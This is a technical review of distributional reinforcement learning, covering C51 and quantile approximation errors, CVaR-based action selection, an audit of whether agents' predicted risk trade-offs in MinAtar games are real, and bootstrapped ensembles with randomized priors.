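Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for C51's projection. A target $y$ between neighbouring grid points $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ puts a share of

$$\frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i}$$

on the lower point and the rest on the upper one. For example, suppose the grid runs from −1 to 1 with a spacing of 0.5, the water gives −1, and γ = 0.9. A policy walks straight into the water. One move before the fatal step, the return is certain to be −0.9. The lower grid point, −1, gets (−0.5 + 0.9)/0.5 = 0.8 of the probability, and −0.5 gets the other 0.2.

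The mean is still −0.9, but the distribution now has a standard deviation of 0.2, even though the return is certain. The cell before that one starts from this blurred distribution and blurs it again.

| Moves before the fatal step | True return | Probability on −1 | On −0.5 | On 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

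In the last row, the agent is certain to drown, but the stored distribution gives a 2% chance of a return of 0, the return for staying out of the water. An agent walking towards a goal worth 1 would produce the same standard deviations with positive returns. The standard deviation therefore doesn't distinguish cells near the water from cells near the goal.

More training would not remove it. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates with this projection converge to a single set of distributions, which can differ from the true ones. The difference shrinks as the grid becomes finer. With a spacing of 0.1, the standard deviation in the last row falls from 0.26 to 0.03. The paper's proof for learning from sampled transitions uses a simpler update than C51's, and the paper leaves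 open whether C51's update converges.

The projection also moves any return below the lowest grid point up to that point. On the grid above, penalties of 1, 5 and 100 all become −1, and one move earlier they all become −0.9. As with clipped rewards, the agent may then prefer a risky route however large the designer makes the penalty. Rowland and colleagues' guarantee weakens as more probability lies outside the grid. QR-DQN avoids this problem because its estimates can take any value.

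Quantiles have a different weakness. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can't in general calculate a state's quantiles from the same quantiles of the next states. Suppose a policy leads from a starting cell to cell X or cell Y with equal probability, and Y never fails. If X fails 18% of the time, the starting cell fails 9% of the time, and its 10% quantile is a success. If X fails 30% of the time, the starting cell fails 15% of the time, and its 10% quantile is a failure. But the 10% quantile of X is a failure in both cases, so the agent can't use it to calculate the starting cell's 10% quantile. An agent can calculate a state's mean from the means of the next states, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means.

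*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, among a broad class of statistics, only sets equivalent to the mean and higher moments can be passed back exactly in this way. C51 and QR-DQN can therefore learn wrong distributions even with a table and complete data. The paper also proves that storing more probabilities or quantiles can make their average error as small as desired, and notes that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

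### Agents that act on the mean

Standard distributional agents choose the action with the highest mean return. The tail of the learned return distribution therefore affects the choice directly only if the designer replaces the mean with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Learning the distribution can still improve performance. Munos (2019) lists a median score of 178% of human level for C51 on 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN. But these scores don't show that C51 has learned more about risk than DQN. Lyle and colleagues also found that the improvement doesn't come from the distributional equation alone.

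They compare an ordinary learner with a distributional one that receives the same transitions. They prove that the mean of each learned distribution equals the ordinary Q-value after every update, provided that the learners use tables, the distributional learner's grid covers all possible returns, and the means start equal to the Q-values. If both agents choose actions based on these mean values, they behave identically, so a table-based distributional agent of this kind would pace on the island whenever its ordinary counterpart did.

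The result extends to some networks whose outputs are weighted sums of fixed features. It holds when training adjusts cumulative probabilities, but can fail when training adjusts the probability of each grid point separately. C51 adjusts separate probabilities and learns its own features, so these proofs don't cover it, and its Q-values could be better or worse than DQN's. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) suggests that predicting the full distribution to get the mean could hurt performance.

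Choosing actions by their mean return can also make the learned distribution unstable. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means converge to the optimal values under repeated exact updates, but the distributions may not settle if several policies are optimal. For example, in the cell before the two actions worth 0.5, the stored distribution includes a 4% chance of failure if the second action has the slightly higher estimated mean, and no chance of failure if the first does. A tiny error in the means can therefore change which distribution is stored.

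### When only one return is possible

Bellemare and colleagues trace the randomness in the return to the reward, the transition to the next state and action, and the return that follows. None of these varies on the four islands of Mani and colleagues if the agent follows a fixed policy without random moves, so every true return distribution is a single point at the Q-value.

The distribution then contains no information about nearby water that the Q-value lacks. In the earlier example of a shore cell and an inland cell two steps from the goal, the best action always returns 0.9 in both cells. The step into the water always returns −1, which is also its Q-value. Choosing by CVaR would change nothing, since the average of the worst 10% of outcomes equals the overall average when all outcomes are the same. This is an inference from the definitions, and Mani and colleagues report no C51 results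 that could test it.

Any spread that C51 learns there must come from training. The projection and changes in the agent's policy are two sources, and a network that confuses cells could be a third. Suppose the network can't distinguish a shore cell from an inland one, and moving east returns −1 from the shore cell and 0 from the inland one. If the cells are equally common in its data, C51 learns a 50% chance of each return for both. This spread reflects a limitation of the network rather than chance in the environment. An agent that chooses by CVaR over the worst half of outcomes would treat the move as certain death even in the inland cell, so using CVaR could make excessive caution on the island worse. A 2026 audit examines whether the risk differences that distributional agents estimate are real.

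The true distribution would be more informative if moves sometimes slipped. In the earlier variant, the best move from each of the two cells slips to the open side one time in ten.

| Best move, slipping 1 time in 10 | Shore cell | Inland cell |
|---|---|---|
| Return without a slip | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Return after a slip | −1 | 0.73 |
| Q-value | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −1 | 0.73 |

The Q-values already rank the cells correctly, but the gap between them is ten times as large in the worst 10% of outcomes. Like Q-learning's targets, C51's leave out the agent's own exploration. A distributional version of SARSA would include it, and so would also learn the chance of a random step into the water.

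### Choosing actions by CVaR

Researchers usually make a distributional agent cautious by having it choose, in each state, the action whose future return has the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR). Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this rule can fail to find the best policy, whether the objective applies CVaR once to the whole return or again at every step.

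Their examples amount to a bet on two coin flips. The agent wins 1 if either flip comes up heads and 0 otherwise, and its objective is to maximize its average over the worst 40% of outcomes. At one point it can take a guaranteed 0.1 instead. Without that option, it gets 0 a quarter of the time, so its average over the worst 40% is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

Suppose the sure 0.1 is available only if the agent loses the first flip. The second flip alone has a CVaR of 0, because it loses half the time, so an agent following the usual rule takes the 0.1. Judged from the start of the game, this is a mistake, because the agent now gets 0.1 in half of all games and its CVaR for the whole game falls from 0.375 to 0.1.

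If the sure 0.1 is instead available only before the first flip, an agent using the usual rule compares it with 0.375 and gambles. Gambling is correct for the whole game but wrong under the step-by-step objective. Under that objective, the second flip is worth 0 and, when the objective is applied again, so is the first, which makes the sure 0.1 better.

Lim and Malik propose tracking past rewards. At the start, the agent sets a threshold $s$ at the relevant quantile of its return. After each reward $r$, it replaces $s$ with $(s-r)/\gamma$, and it chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the first coin game, the threshold is 1 and stays there after the lost flip. Gambling then has an expected shortfall of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for taking the sure 0.1, so the agent correctly gambles.

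Both rules were tested on a task with three decisions in a row. One action had an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The best fixed policy switches to the riskier action once CVaR covers more than about the worst 63% of outcomes. In the last state, the usual rule chose the safer action up to about 83%. The new rule did better at every level tested.

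In the Atari game Asterix, agents that used the usual rule for improving the worst 25% of returns did worse on those returns than agents that maximized the mean, and their average return was also lower. The comparison covers three training runs of 30 million steps per method, and Lim and Malik note that longer training might change the outcome.

For their remedy, they prove that the best policy is stable under the new update in certain cases where that policy depends on the current state alone, but they do not prove that learning will reach it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that errors in the learned distribution also affect the threshold. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) still cites the negative result against the usual rule.

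### A machine-replacement test

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests distributional agents on a small task where caution and the highest average return require different choices. An agent moves along a chain of 11 states and decides at each one whether to replace a machine. Rewards are random and vary most near the end of the chain. Never replacing the machine gives the highest average return, but replacing it in one late state gives the highest average over the worst 10% of returns.

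The agents learned from 100,000 transitions that a random policy had collected from starting points all over the chain, so they didn't need to explore. C51, IQN and the new agent, Value Flows, chose actions by CVaR, while an ordinary Q-learning agent maximized the mean return. Value Flows represents the return distribution with a network that turns random noise into sampled returns.

| Agent | Result over four training runs |
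|---|---|
| IQN | Best CVaR policy after about 600 gradient steps |
| Value Flows | Best CVaR policy after about 600 gradient steps |
| C51 | Did not converge to the best CVaR policy within 5,000 gradient steps |
| Q-learning | Best average return almost immediately, but no risk-sensitive policy |

IQN's success shows that an agent can learn enough about the lower tail from rewards alone to change its behaviour appropriately. Q-learning's result is less surprising because it achieved its goal, which doesn't include the tail. C51 failed with the same data and objective as IQN, so storing a distribution was not enough by itself. The experiment compares complete algorithms, so it doesn't show why C51 failed.

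The task also suits distributional agents much better than the island does, because the task's risk comes from random rewards and its data cover the states well. Dong and colleagues measured the CVaR of the agents' policies, so the results don't show how accurately the agents ranked all 11 states by risk.

One test compared the returns predicted by three distributional agents with the returns of 5,000 recorded attempts at a simulated robot task with windows and drawers. The attempts came from a different policy than the training data, which made the test harder. C51 predicted a noisy distribution with several false peaks, while CODAC, a quantile-based agent, put nearly all the probability around one return. Value Flows had about a third of the error of the better of these two.

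## Are the risk differences that distributional agents report real?

IQN's cautious policy on the machine-replacement task doesn't show that its predicted return distribution was correct in every state. That accuracy matters when designers use such distributions to explain an agent's behaviour or trigger a safety alarm. In *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad (2026) compared trained agents' predicted distributions with simulated returns, one state at a time. In simplified Atari games, most of the largest risk differences that the agents predicted between two actions did not exist. The audit is a single-author preprint, first posted in July 2026 and later retitled. Searches found no independent replication or published reply.

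### Measuring a predicted trade-off

In each state, Prasad takes the two actions with the highest predicted mean returns and checks whether the agent predicts a risk trade-off between them, meaning that neither action is at least as good as the other at every quantile of the return. The measure is called the excess Wasserstein gap:

$$\Delta = W_1 - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two actions' mean returns. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average absolute difference between the two actions' returns at matching quantiles.

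For example, suppose one action always returns 0.5 and the other returns −0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The second action returns 1 less than the first in the lower half of outcomes and 1 more in the upper half, so the distance is 1. Both means are 0.5, so their difference is 0 and the excess is 1. A cautious agent would take the sure 0.5, while an agent that only maximized the mean would be indifferent.

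If the coin paid 1 or 3 instead, it would beat the sure 0.5 by 0.5 in the lower half and by 2.5 in the upper half. The distance and the difference in means would both be 1.5, so the excess would be 0. The coin's return would still vary more, but even its worse outcome would be better than the sure 0.5, so a cautious agent would have no reason to refuse it. Prasad shows that the excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. CVaR then ranks the two actions in the same order as the mean, whatever fraction of outcomes it covers.

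In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, a guaranteed 0.5 and an action with a 4% chance of failure had the same Q-value. Their excess is 0.84, so this measure distinguishes them.

### Restarting the games

The main tests used three games from *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019), a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and has to surface for air. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies. Each brick, enemy or treasure is worth 1, and Seaquest adds a bonus for surfacing with six rescued divers. Failure ends the episode but brings no negative reward, so the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned later. Outcomes are partly random because the game repeats the previous action 10% of the time and some objects appear in random places.

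Prasad trained QR-DQN five times on each game, and C51 and IQN three times each, for 33 runs in total. Each trained agent then played until it had visited 2,000 different states, and Prasad ranked these by the agent's predicted excess. The audit tested 49 states per run from across the whole ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.

To find the true return distributions, Prasad saved copies of the game in each state. For each of the two actions, Prasad restarted the game from a saved copy 2,000 times, forced the agent to take that action, and then let it follow its greedy policy until the episode ended or 1,000 steps had passed. Young and Tian note that Seaquest and Asterix hide some information from the player, such as when objects will next move, so Prasad saved up to 16 copies from different visits to the same observed state.

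The audit applied two statistical tests to each state. The refutation test recalculated the simulated excess on 500 random resamples of the returns, and counted the agent's prediction as refuted if it was larger than 97.5% of the results. The confirmation test split the returns of one action into two halves 200 times and calculated the excess between the halves each time. Both halves come from the same distribution, so any excess is noise. Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if the simulated excess between the two actions was larger than this noise. Both tests included a correction that kept the expected share of false findings at 10% for each game. A prediction could also be neither confirmed nor refuted, usually because it was too small to test.

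Prasad reached this design after two earlier audits produced wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart played out the same future and all the risk that the agents predicted seemed to be false. Prasad noticed the mistake because a game with randomly placed enemies can't have only one future. The final version gives each restarted copy a new random seed.

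The next audit used only 200 restarts per action and treated any simulated excess above 0.05 as real. It confirmed two thirds of the predictions, but all the confirmations were noise. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, pairs of 200-return samples from the same action had an average excess of about 0.07, and 5% of pairs had an excess above 0.22. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 2,000 restarts the 5% threshold would fall from 0.22 to about 0.07. In the final audit, 0.07 was also roughly the smallest trade-off the confirmation test could detect in a typical state.

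### The largest predictions were mostly false

The table shows how often the tests refuted a prediction from the top 2% of an agent's ranking.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The tests refuted between 5% and 20% of predictions lower in the ranking. A prediction of 0.02 is too small to refute even if it is false, so the smaller predictions weren't necessarily more accurate. After correction, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and simulated excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of agent and game.

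The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the player could no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return for both actions, but QR-DQN predicted wide distributions for the two actions, with an excess of up to 0.44. Prasad tested 70 Breakout states from the top 2% of the QR-DQN rankings, and 14 of them were of this kind.

The false predictions also differed from one training run to the next. When Prasad gave the same states to QR-DQN agents from the other four runs on the same game, the excess they predicted was typically only 3.8% as large. If the excess reflected a real feature of the game, the runs should have agreed more. Across the 33 runs, an agent's score was unrelated to its refutation rate. Further training didn't lower the refutation rate in Breakout, which was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the average score rose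 from 8.6 to 14.4.

Prasad attributes the false trade-offs to training, particularly to bootstrapped targets that change with the agent's policy. This would explain why agents that store distributions differently make similar errors. It also fits the problem that Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) set out to solve, which is that a predicted spread can reflect both chance in the environment and a lack of data. But the audit did not vary the targets, the policy changes and the network separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

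Too few quantiles can also distort a distribution. In a small example from *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023), an agent with two quantiles put half the probability on a return of 20, although the true return is always below 20. With 100 quantiles, the fit was very close. Prasad's QR-DQN used 51, so a shortage of quantiles probably explains only part of the error.

An inaccurate return distribution can still have a reasonable mean, which may be why these agents played well. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) gives an example from a small chain of states with a reward only at the end. One training objective could make the predicted distribution collapse, but the collapsed distribution's mean stayed close to the means from objectives that fitted the distribution well.

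### Pretrained Atari agents

Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents that other developers had trained on the original Atari games. The Breakout agent was a strong player, with an average score of 387 after 10 million training steps, according to its model card, Stable Baselines3's *QRDQN Agent playing BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4*. The tests refuted all 14 of its largest predictions. The predicted excess averaged 0.184, while the simulated excess averaged 0.000. For the Seaquest agent, the tests refuted only 2 of 14 predictions, but these averaged 0.021, and most were too small to test. The tests confirmed no trade-off for either agent.

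Both agents had trained on versions of the games without random action repeats, so their predicted spread could not have represented the randomness in the audit, which repeated the previous action 25% of the time. The result shows how large a false trade-off can become in a full-sized game, but it isn't a fair test of whether an agent can learn real risk in one. Prasad tried to train new Atari agents with random repeats, but they didn't reach competitive scores with the computing power available.

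The caveat makes the result more relevant to Mani and colleagues' island, where moves were also reliable and any spread C51 learned would have been just as false.

### A corridor with known gambles

An audit that never confirms anything might be unable to detect real trade-offs. Prasad checked for this with RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At every step the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 0.5 plus or minus some amount, with equal probability. The amount is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. It varies across steps and episodes, and the agent receives it as input. When the amount is 1, the choice is the same as the earlier one between a sure 0.5 and a coin flip that gives −0.5 or 1.5.

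Both actions have the same expected reward, so correct Q-values would be equal and an ordinary DQN could not distinguish them. Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents for 500,000 steps. The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of the 147 states tested. In the other four, the gamble amount was 0. Predicted and simulated excess had a correlation of 0.92. In the 143 states with a clear difference in CVaR, the action with the higher predicted CVaR was safer at least 99% of the time.

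In a second version, Prasad used much smaller gambles to check whether the audit could detect faint trade-offs.

| Gamble amount | States tested | Trade-offs confirmed | Average simulated excess | Average predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

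The agents ranked the gambles well, with a correlation of 0.89, but predicted less than half of the true excess. They also predicted very small trade-offs where none existed, and the tests refuted 6 of the 10 predictions at a gamble amount of 0.

RiskyGrid is strong evidence that an agent can learn about risk from reward alone. Nobody labelled the gambles as risky, but the agents learned from their rewards that a larger number in the input meant a wider spread of returns. The network design and training method were the same as in MinAtar, so neither prevents QR-DQN from representing risk in general. RiskyGrid also had bootstrapped targets and a changing policy, so these don't always produce large false trade-offs.

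However, risk is unusually easy to learn in the corridor because the input includes the size of each gamble, the result arrives immediately, and the agents experience many different sizes. In MinAtar, an agent would have to work out from the positions of moving objects how much its future rewards might vary. Agents also can't fail in RiskyGrid, because a lost gamble lowers the reward without ending the episode. They therefore learned about aleatoric uncertainty, not the distance to a failure or its probability. Prasad trained only QR-DQN in RiskyGrid, so the result doesn't show that C51 or IQN would do as well.

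### Did the games contain any trade-offs?

Prasad concludes from the contrast between RiskyGrid and MinAtar that the MinAtar agents' predictions contain no information about risk. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the MinAtar games may have offered almost no trade-offs to learn.

The confirmation test compares the simulated returns of two actions and doesn't use the agent's prediction. The lack of confirmed trade-offs in 1,617 states therefore means that the simulations detected none, and an agent with perfect predictions would have had the same result. Prasad accepts that the result is partly due to the games, and bases the main conclusion on the refuted predictions.

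The correlations near zero have a similar explanation. If the true excess is close to zero in every state, the simulated values differ mostly because of sampling noise, which no agent could predict.

Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its 49 tested states, keeping their sizes the same. Over 1,000 shuffles, the tests refuted an average of 81% of the predictions in the top 2%, compared with 79% before shuffling. Prasad concludes that the agents placed their largest predictions no better than chance. But if none of the tested states has a real trade-off, a prediction of 0.2 is false in any of them, and shuffling can't make much difference. An agent that could recognize real trade-offs elsewhere might give the same result.

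The refutations do not depend on how common trade-offs are. These agents repeatedly made errors such as predicting an excess of 0.2 where the true value was 0. The errors were modest compared with the rewards. In Breakout, the largest 2% of QR-DQN's predictions averaged about 0.18 at the end of training, less than a fifth of the reward for one brick. Errors of this size could still hide small risks. In RiskyGrid, a true excess of 0.08 produced a prediction of only about 0.02, which would be hard to notice among false predictions nine times as large.

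Theory also gives a reason to expect few trade-offs in MinAtar. The audit forces an action for one step and then returns control to the agent, which can often reverse a move on the next step. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove that as decisions become more frequent, the return distributions of the available actions become indistinguishable. They study systems that change continuously, so the proof doesn't apply directly to a game on a grid. In RiskyGrid, unlike MinAtar, each action immediately changes the reward and the agent can't undo that change.

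Wiltzer and colleagues also found that as an agent makes decisions more often, the differences between distributions can shrink more slowly than the differences between means. If it makes decisions four times as often, the gap between two means falls to about a quarter, but the gap between the distributions may only halve. Some fast-moving environments could therefore contain clear trade-offs between actions with nearly equal means. An audit in such an environment would better test whether agents can learn risk that their input doesn't show directly.

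### Acting on the predicted tail

Prasad also tested whether a designer could make an agent safer by choosing actions according to their predicted CVaR. The test used states from the top 2% in which the two actions' simulated returns clearly differed in CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. The table shows how often the action with the higher predicted CVaR was the safer one, with the figures for the action with the higher predicted mean in brackets.

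| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% (44%) | 34% (63%) | 52% (48%) |
| C51 | 65% (71%) | 28% (56%) | 36% (57%) |
| IQN | 79% (42%) | 51% (49%) | 47% (73%) |

Choosing by CVaR helped QR-DQN and IQN in Breakout, but in Seaquest it made QR-DQN less safe than choosing by the mean. C51 did worse with CVaR in all three games. The samples are small: QR-DQN's 81% is 22 of 27 states and its 34% is 12 of 35, and several states come from the same training run. These results are enough to show that a designer can't rely on CVaR to identify the safer choice, but not to estimate precisely how well it works in each game.

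The test also depends on how well the agents estimate means. The audit found no trade-offs in these states, so the action with the higher true CVaR should usually also have the higher true mean. An agent with accurate means would have chosen the safer action nearly every time. QR-DQN's 44% in Breakout suggests that its predicted means often ranked the two actions in the wrong order. Its predicted lower tail ranked them more accurately, but this isn't evidence that it had learned a real trade-off between risk and reward.

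### Attempted repairs

One possible fix is to make the agent cautious during training. Prasad trained a version of QR-DQN that used CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes both to choose actions and to build its targets. The tests refuted 98% of its largest predictions in Breakout, 95% in Seaquest and 88% in Asterix. However, this agent used the standard CVaR rule, which Lim and Malik had already shown can fail to find the best policy. Prasad did not test their alternative, which tracks past rewards.

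Averaging the predictions of five QR-DQN networks helped in two of the games.

| Largest predictions refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network from the ensemble | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of five networks | 81% | 98% | 57% |

The average still had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the simulated excess. The audit of the ensemble also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. Most of the eight are probably real under the ensemble's policy, because this test uses only simulated returns. Breakout therefore has some trade-offs, although they seem to be rare.

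Prasad then tried to correct the predictions after training. Using one set of states, Prasad fitted the rule that best converted predicted excess into simulated excess without reversing the order of any two predictions. When applied to other states, the rule reduced the refutation rate in Breakout from 82% to 23%, but only by shrinking the predictions to 12% of their original size. In RiskyGrid, the same method preserved 99% of the real trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the MinAtar predictions are uninformative, not just wrong in scale. But when hardly any real trade-offs exist, shrinking every prediction towards zero is the right correction, so this test can't show whether the agents would have recognized real ones.

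Prasad retrained QR-DQN's output directly on the simulated return distributions of about 24 states per run. In states left out of this training, the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and simulated distributions fell from 2.13 to 1.12. The network could therefore represent the true distributions much better than it had learned to from reward. But the share of refuted trade-offs in those states rose from 25% to 33%. An excess depends on a small difference between two predicted distributions, and both distributions can become more accurate without the difference becoming more accurate.

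Without simulations, a designer has no good way to recognize the false trade-offs. Prasad trained a classifier to predict which trade-offs would be refuted, using 13 features of the predicted distributions, such as their spread and how often they crossed, but it did no better than a rule based only on the size of the predicted excess.

### Comparing actions and comparing states

The audit compares two actions within a state, so it can't show whether an agent separates risky states from safe ones. In Breakout, for example, an agent might correctly predict much lower returns in lost-ball states than in states where the ball is still in play. It would still fail the audit if it predicted a false trade-off between moving left and moving right.

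The audit also leaves out the most dangerous actions, because it tests only the two with the highest predicted means. On the island, a step into the water would normally rank last. Even if the audit included that step, the true excess would be zero, because the moves are reliable and staying on land is certain to give a better return. An agent could therefore pass by correctly predicting no trade-offs anywhere on the island, even if its values did not distinguish the shore from the interior.

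Prasad released the trained agents, the code and the simulated returns for every tested state. The MinAtar and RiskyGrid experiments cost less than $9 in computing time. Other researchers could use this material to compare states instead of actions. They could rank each run's 49 states by the average or the lower tail of their simulated returns, then check how closely the agent's predictions follow that order.

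## Do bootstrapped ensembles represent risk better?

Averaging five QR-DQN networks removed some of the false trade-offs in Prasad's audit. But averaging discards the disagreement between networks, which is what a bootstrapped ensemble adds to an agent. When the estimates for a state differ widely, the agent probably has little data about it, but the state isn't necessarily dangerous.

### How Bootstrapped DQN works

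Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built an ensemble into a single network. In their Atari version, the lower layers are the same as in an ordinary DQN. Above them the network splits into ten heads, which start from different random weights. Each head outputs its own Q-value for every action. The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, it picks one head at random and takes that head's greedy actions until the episode ends.
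2. After each move, it stores the transition in the replay buffer with a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per head. Each entry is 1 with probability $p$.
3. In training, a head learns only from transitions for which its entry is 1.
4. Each head learns towards its own target, which uses that head's estimate for the next state.
5. The shared layers learn from the errors of all the heads.

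The masks imitate the bootstrap, a statistical method that judges how uncertain a result is by recalculating it on random resamples of the data.

Separate targets matter because they pass disagreement back to earlier states. Suppose a move brings no reward and leads to a state that three heads value at −1, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, their targets for the move are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, so the heads disagree about the move too. If they all learned from the average of these targets, they would agree that the move is worth 0, even though they still disagree about the state it leads to.

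Following one head for a whole episode makes exploration more persistent. An ε-greedy agent on the island needs a run of lucky random moves to reach a distant goal, but a head that happens to overvalue the far side can lead the agent there. Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of states with the best reward at the far end. Agents that used the same network but switched heads at every step or followed a majority vote failed to explore long chains.

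On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, and their best scores were roughly similar. The agent performed about equally well for every value of the masks' parameter $p$ that the researchers tried, so they set $p$ to 1 to save computing time, and every head learned from all the data. The heads in these experiments therefore differed because of their initial weights and separate targets, not resampling.

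### Disagreement and danger

Suppose a state leads to failure 30% of the time, failure gives a reward of −1, and all other rewards are zero. The state's value is −0.3, and its outcomes have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), about 0.46, however often the agent visits it. The standard error of the estimated value is 0.46 divided by the square root of the number of visits, so it falls from 0.145 after 10 visits to 0.0145 after 1,000. If each head has its own table and learns from a random half of the visits, the heads' estimates differ by about this standard error.

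| State | Failure probability | Visits | Spread of outcomes | Disagreement between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, unfamiliar | 30% | 10 | 0.46 | 0.145 |
| Risky, familiar | 30% | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.0145 |
| Deadly, familiar | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, never visited | 0% | 0 | 0 | Set by the initial values, possibly large |

An agent that judged danger only by how much its heads disagreed would avoid the safe state it had never visited and enter the deadly state whose value it had learned well. The heads represent the deadly state's danger through their average value of −1, which an accurate DQN would also give.

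*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a fair coin to illustrate the difference between disagreement and spread. As the flips accumulate, beliefs about the probability of heads concentrate around 0.5, while a distributional agent's estimate approaches the distribution of the flips, with half its probability at 0 and half at 1.

In the 2016 paper, Osband and colleagues were more hopeful about safety and suggested that votes across heads could be crucial where taking a poorly understood action is dangerous. In their videos of Atari play, however, the heads agreed at clearly crucial decision points and differed at less important ones. If a wrong move at a crucial point loses the game, the heads disagree least in the most dangerous situations. This pattern was seen in videos and not measured, but it fits the arithmetic above.

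Resampling can also miss danger in states the agent has visited only a few times. If the agent fails on 5% of visits to a state, there is a 60% chance that ten visits will include no failures. In that case, every resample of those visits contains only successes, so all the heads learn a value near 0, as they would for a safe state.

### Randomized priors

An ensemble's predictions can agree too closely even where it has no data. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never received a reward, all its heads may learn to predict zero for every state, including states it has never seen, which gives the agent no reason to explore.

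Their remedy adds a fixed random network to each head:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

Training changes only $f_k$, while the prior function $p_k$ stays fixed. If the prior gives a familiar move a value of 0.3 and its true value is 0, $f_k$ learns to output −0.3 there. Training does not force $f_k$ to cancel the prior for moves far from the data. The heads have different priors, so their value estimates for unfamiliar states continue to differ, and some of those estimates are high.

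The 2018 experiments included a chain in which an agent makes $N$ moves per episode. Each move to the right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, and an agent that always moves right receives 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99. Every other policy receives a total of zero or less. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward. The researchers tested ensembles of 20 heads on chains of up to 60 moves. A plain ensemble did much better than ε-greedy exploration, but only the ensemble with priors kept learning efficiently as the chains grew longer.

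In another task, a pole hangs from a cart. The agent gets a reward of −0.1 for moving the cart and a positive reward only while the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre. The ensemble with priors learned to swing the pole up. DQN, a plain ensemble and a distributional agent called D4PG never earned a positive return.

Both tasks resemble the island in that doing little is safe and the way to the reward starts with penalties. They are good evidence that an ensemble with priors can get an agent past such penalties to the reward. But neither task has a failure to avoid, and the researchers measured learning and rewards, not how the values ranked dangerous states.

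Priors could even lead the agent into danger. Some heads will overvalue an untried step into the water, and an agent that follows one of them will take that step. Priors also wouldn't help much in the state with ten lucky visits, because a well-trained head fits its data whatever its prior.

### Two networks and a windy cliff

An agent could combine the two approaches, using return distributions for chance and disagreement for missing data. Clements and colleagues did this with two extra networks, A and B, each of which predicts $N$ quantiles of the return. If $y_i$ is the prediction for quantile $i$, their estimates are

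$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (y_i^A - y_i^B)^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{cov}_i(y^A, y^B)$$

The covariance is high when both networks predict low returns at the same quantiles and high returns at the same quantiles. Errors that the networks do not share tend to cancel out.

For example, suppose an action always returns 0, but the networks were trained on little data about it. Network A predicts 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3 for four quantiles, and network B predicts 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. Network A's predictions have a variance of 0.09, so an agent with only this network would treat the action as risky. The formulas give an aleatoric variance of 0 and an epistemic variance of 0.09, which is correct because all the spread comes from a lack of data.

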